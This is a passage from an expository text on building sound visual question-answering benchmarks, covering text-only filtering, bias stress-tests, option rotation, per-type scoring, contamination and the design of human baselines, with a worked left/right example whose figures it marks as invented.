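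Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, had four language models answer each of MMMU's college-level questions ten times. They dropped a question if at least three models got it right more than five times. They then raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, another model filtered them and people checked the result, which left 1,730 questions.

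The two rules lead to different mistakes. If every model guessed at random each time on four-option questions with no clues in their text, MMStar's rule would discard about a third of the questions, while MMMU-Pro's would discard almost none. But MMMU-Pro's rule keeps a question that two of the four models can reliably answer without the image.

After the filtering, 22 language models scored no higher than 26.4% on MMStar, where random guessing scores 24.6%. Eight of these models had been used for the filtering, so their low scores were almost guaranteed. The other models' low scores are better evidence that the questions need the images.

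Extra options also lower scores by making lucky guesses less likely, regardless of visual ability. GPT-4o fell from 64.7% with four options to 54.0% with ten, but its chance-corrected score fell from 0.53 to 0.47, so nearly half of the drop came from fewer lucky guesses.

### Why filtered tests still leak

A text-only filter removes only the questions that its models can answer without the image, and later models can answer more. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of MMMU-Pro correctly without images, although the questions had already passed such a filter.

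The filtering models also had no training on the benchmark, so they could not have learned its regularities. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a small language model trained to pick the right answer from the options, without the question or the image, scored 51% on MMMU-Pro. Random choice scores about 13%. One likely cause is that GPT-4o wrote most of the wrong options. Ruling out all of those would narrow ten options to four, but guessing among four would score only 25%, so there must be other clues as well.

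Filtering can make a test easier for a model trained to guess from the answer options alone. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, a text-only test in which models choose how an everyday situation continues. When shown only the options, untrained models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but trained models score 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

Filtering can also remove most of a benchmark's questions. Yuan and colleagues filtered out faulty questions, guessable questions, and questions that nearly every model got right, which left 15.7% of the MMMU questions in their collection. Across all 18 benchmarks, the ranking of 27 models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). Filtering therefore matters more for claims about how well models use images than for deciding which model is best.

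### The Test-Set Stress-Test

If trained guessers can find clues that untrained ones miss, the builder should train one before the test comes out. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a procedure for this, the Test-Set Stress-Test:

1. Divide the test into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the questions, options and answers from four parts, without the images.
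3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth part.
4. Repeat this until each part has been the fifth part once.

The model was not trained on the questions it answers, so it can't have memorised them. If training raises its score, the test must contain patterns that many of its questions share. A question's bias score is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The whole procedure takes about 20 minutes for a seven-billion-parameter model on four specialised processors.

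Brown and colleagues applied it to four benchmarks. Of these, VSI-Bench asks about the layout of rooms in videos, CV-Bench about objects in photographs, and VideoMME about videos in general. A later version of their paper replaced the gains reported in the first version, from November 2025, with much smaller ones.

| Benchmark | Blind score, untrained | Blind score, trained | Gain, first version | Gain, later version |
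|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1 | 73.4 | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0 | 56.4 | 31.4 | 17.9 |
| MMMU | 34.9 | 43.5 | 8.6 | −0.7 |
| VideoMME | 35.3 | 41.7 | 6.4 | 4.1 |

The scores are from the first version. On another measure in the later version, the gain on MMMU is 5.4 points. In both versions, the guesser gained most on CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates.

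The patterns are easy to spot. In CV-Bench's questions about depth, "keyboard" and "clothes" were the right answer every time they appeared. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions had an answer of three or less. VSI-Bench also has questions about the size of objects, but the dishwashers in its videos averaged 90 centimetres with a standard deviation of only three, so a model that has learned the usual size doesn't need the video.

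When a model learns these patterns in training, its vision can seem to have improved. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made the same way as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so nearly all the improvement could have come from patterns in the questions.

One way to repair a benchmark is to delete a batch of questions with high bias scores, retrain the guesser and repeat. Retraining matters because deleting one pattern can make another more useful. On VSI-Bench, this process removed 937 of 3,056 questions. Seeing the videos then raised the trained video model's score by 16.6 points, up from 12.4 before the deletions, while the untrained model's gain barely changed (from 10.8 to 11.0).

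Pruning also makes a test less typical. If the builder deletes questions about dishwashers of normal size, the remaining dishwashers are unusual, and a model may do worse on them than it would in real kitchens. The stress test is therefore most useful early, when the builder can still collect better examples instead of deleting questions.

### Clues in the picture

The image can also give an answer away. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, includes a run that gives models the image and the options but no question. A high score in that run would mean that the right option is the one that best matches the image, so models need not understand the question.

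He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, looked for such clues in tests of whether models notice that a picture does not contain the answer. One benchmark, TUBench, made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A small classifier given only image features could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones more than 99% of the time, because it only had to detect blank cells.

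For their own benchmark, He and Chen used unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording gave away the answer. Classifiers given only the text or only the image then scored about 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But only 1,852 of the 30,386 candidate questions made it into the benchmark.

### Rotating the options

Some models prefer a particular letter or position when answering multiple-choice questions. *MMBench* (2023) introduced CircularEval to keep such preferences from counting as knowledge. It asks a four-option question four times, moving each option by one place each time, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A model that always answers "A" drops from 25% to zero, and one that guesses at random drops from 25% to 0.4%. This takes up to four times as many runs, though testers can stop at the first wrong answer.

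*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) reports that rotation lowered GPT-5-nano's score from 71.0% to 48.0% on one spatial benchmark, SITE, and from 31.3% to 9.8% on another, MMSI. If MMSI's questions have four options, rotation mostly removed lucky guesses there, because the chance-corrected score is 0.08 without rotation and 0.09 with it.

Rotation also penalises models that make occasional random errors, so a drop in score does not prove a preference for certain positions. The models ranked in broadly the same order with and without rotation, and the study concludes that unrotated scores are good enough for comparing models. Rotation matters more when the claim is about how many questions a model can actually answer.

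### Giving rare questions their weight

An overall average hides failures on rare question types. In the first VQA dataset, answering every "why" and "where" question correctly would contribute only 4.1 points, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024).

Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, therefore built a dataset, TDIUC, with 12 explicit types of question. One type consists of absurd questions, to which the right answer is "does not apply". A builder can score each type separately and then average the types. *Accuracy vs. Complexity* (2020) uses two such averages on TDIUC, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean and the harmonic mean:

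harmonic mean = n / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

The harmonic mean of a model's accuracy across question types is the number of types divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the accuracies. Suppose a model scores 90% on 11 types and 10% on the twelfth, which makes up 1% of the questions. Its overall accuracy is 89.2%, its arithmetic mean over types is 83.3%, and its harmonic mean is 54%. Because the harmonic mean drops sharply when a model fails on even one type, it keeps a builder from mistaking high accuracy on common types for high accuracy on all of them.

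The harmonic mean is sensitive to statistical noise when a type has few questions. If the twelfth type has only ten, one more correct answer raises its accuracy from 10% to 20% and the harmonic mean from 54% to 70%. A test that uses this mean therefore needs enough questions of every type. Publishing the separate scores also helps, because a score of zero on one type reduces the mean to zero regardless of the others.

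### Keeping the questions unseen

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* proposes measuring this by taking a vision-language model's score without the images and subtracting the score of its underlying language model before any training on images. Sphinx-X-MoE, for example, scored 43.6% on MMMU without the images, and its language model scored 25.7%. The paper attributes the 17.9-point difference to leaked questions. But the same language model scored 35.1% after seeing two worked examples, so about half of the difference may come from learning how to answer in the expected form.

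Private tests prevent this kind of training, and Asadi and colleagues call for more of them. But outsiders cannot check the answers for errors, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its maker. As a compromise, *Science Edge Evaluation* publishes some of its questions and reports how much better each model does on those than on the whole set. A large difference suggests that a model was trained on the public questions, provided that they are as hard as the private ones.

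Builders can also replace the questions regularly. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores from different years are comparable only if builders run some of the same models on both versions.

### People as part of the design

Designing a human baseline involves as many choices as designing the test itself, but few papers describe those choices. *HumanVQA* includes a survey of 101 papers that introduced visual benchmarks. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without reporting the number of participants. Only one paper mentioned a time limit.

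The study also measured how much viewing conditions affect human scores. One hundred people answered 960 two-option questions from ten benchmarks online. They scored 66.9% when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the lower score, and six of those also beat the higher one. Whether the other seven of the 13 were "above human" depended on how the people had viewed the pictures.

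Even 81.0% is not a limit on what people can do. On V\*, which tests small details in large photographs, people scored 60.6% under the best conditions, although the published human score is 98.95%. Many of the details were probably too small to see, because the pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide and participants could not zoom in.

People and models also need the same answer options. On a subset of the questions, restoring the original options (up to five per question) lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. *HumanVQA* recommends showing people the question first, setting no time limit, allowing zoom where details matter, and using the same questions, options and scoring for people and models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, also requires reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited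 and how their test differed from the model's. These requirements suit visual tests equally well.

Some human scores are estimated rather than measured. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues reused experts' answers to the original MMMU. Where an expert had left no written working, they replaced the answer with a random choice from the enlarged list of options. They also assumed that people would do equally well when the question was part of a screenshot. Their estimates run from 73.0% to 85.4%, depending on the group of experts, and nobody has confirmed them by giving people the new test.

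The number of questions limits how precise a human score can be. If people get 97 of 100 questions right, the standard error is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 100) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. The 95% range runs from about 91.5% to 99%, so a model that scores 94% might be as good as people or clearly worse. The human scores for What'sUp and its companion tests came from 100 examples each, which was enough to show that BLIP was far behind but would not be enough to show that a model had caught up. Having more people answer the same 100 questions would not solve this, because the uncertainty comes from which questions are in the sample. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take almost 1,200 questions.

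If the claim is about accuracy, the test's builder should score people's answers against a verified answer key rather than against other people's answers as VQA v2 does.

### A left/right test from start to finish

Suppose a test designer wants to know whether models can tell which of two objects is on the left from the camera's position. The designer chooses 200 pairs of objects that are usually arranged the same way, such as a fork to the left of a plate or a computer mouse to the right of a keyboard. Each pair appears in two photographs, one with the usual arrangement and one with the objects reversed. Both photographs come with the same question, so the correct answer is "left" for one and "right" for the other. The question mentions "left" first for half of the pairs and "right" first for the other half.

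The builder adds two controls. In one, the model is shown a blank image and must still answer every question. In the other, the photograph shows neither object, and the model may reply that they are not there. Ten people answer all 400 questions, with no time limit. They see the two photographs of a pair on different days, so they are less likely to remember their first answer.

The percentages below are invented. The guesser picks "left" or "right" at random. The second model recognises the objects but always answers with their usual arrangement. The third uses the objects' positions in the photograph, but sometimes answers with the usual arrangement instead. For comparison, the top row gives accuracy on everyday photographs, in which 80% of the objects are in their usual places.

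| Measure | Guesser | Follows priors | Uses the image | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyday photographs | 50 | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| Accuracy, matched photographs | 50 | 50 | 91 | 98 |
| Accuracy, blank image | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| Same answer with photograph and blank image | 50 | 100 | 57 | – |
| Reports that the objects are missing | 0 | 90 | 90 | 99 |
| Answer changes between the two photographs | 50 | 0 | 86 | 98 |
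| Both photographs right (pair accuracy) | 25 | 0 | 84 | 97 |

On everyday photographs, the model that follows priors looks fairly competent. On matched photographs it scores 50%, the same as the guesser. The test is designed so that every model scores about 50% on blank images, so blank-image accuracy can't distinguish between them. It serves as a check on the test, because a much higher score would mean that something other than the photograph was revealing the answers.

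The photographs without the objects expose only the guesser. The model that follows priors passes this control because it recognises forks and plates, and it needs the image to do so. But it gives the same answer when the two matched photographs are swapped, so it never gets both right. Pair accuracy best separates the model that uses the image from the others. That model scores 84%, compared with 25% for the guesser and zero for the model that follows priors.

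The third model got both photographs right for 168 pairs, one right for 28 and neither right for four. For each of the 28 pairs, it gave the usual arrangement for both photographs. That is why, in the other rows, its answers match its blank-image answers slightly more than half the time, and why it does better on everyday photographs (95%) than on matched ones (91%). With 200 pairs, its pair accuracy has a standard error of 2.6 points, so its 13-point gap with people is very unlikely to be due to chance.

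### What a pass means

These results would show that the third model can usually tell left from right, as seen from the camera, for two household objects in clear photographs. The test would not cover crowded rooms or the viewpoint of someone facing the camera. Its designer could add those cases, but any test covers a limited range.

A test's design also cannot settle whether passing amounts to understanding, because people mean different things by the word. Brown and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for a refrigerator's height and reports the usual height. That is a shortcut in a test of measuring from pictures, but a good answer in a test of knowledge about kitchens. Someone might say that a model understands "left" if it answers correctly from any viewpoint, which more photographs could test. Someone else might require the model to reach its answers in a particular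 way, which answers alone cannot establish because different processes can produce the same answers. Test builders who want to make claims about understanding have to say which meaning they intend before choosing the pictures.
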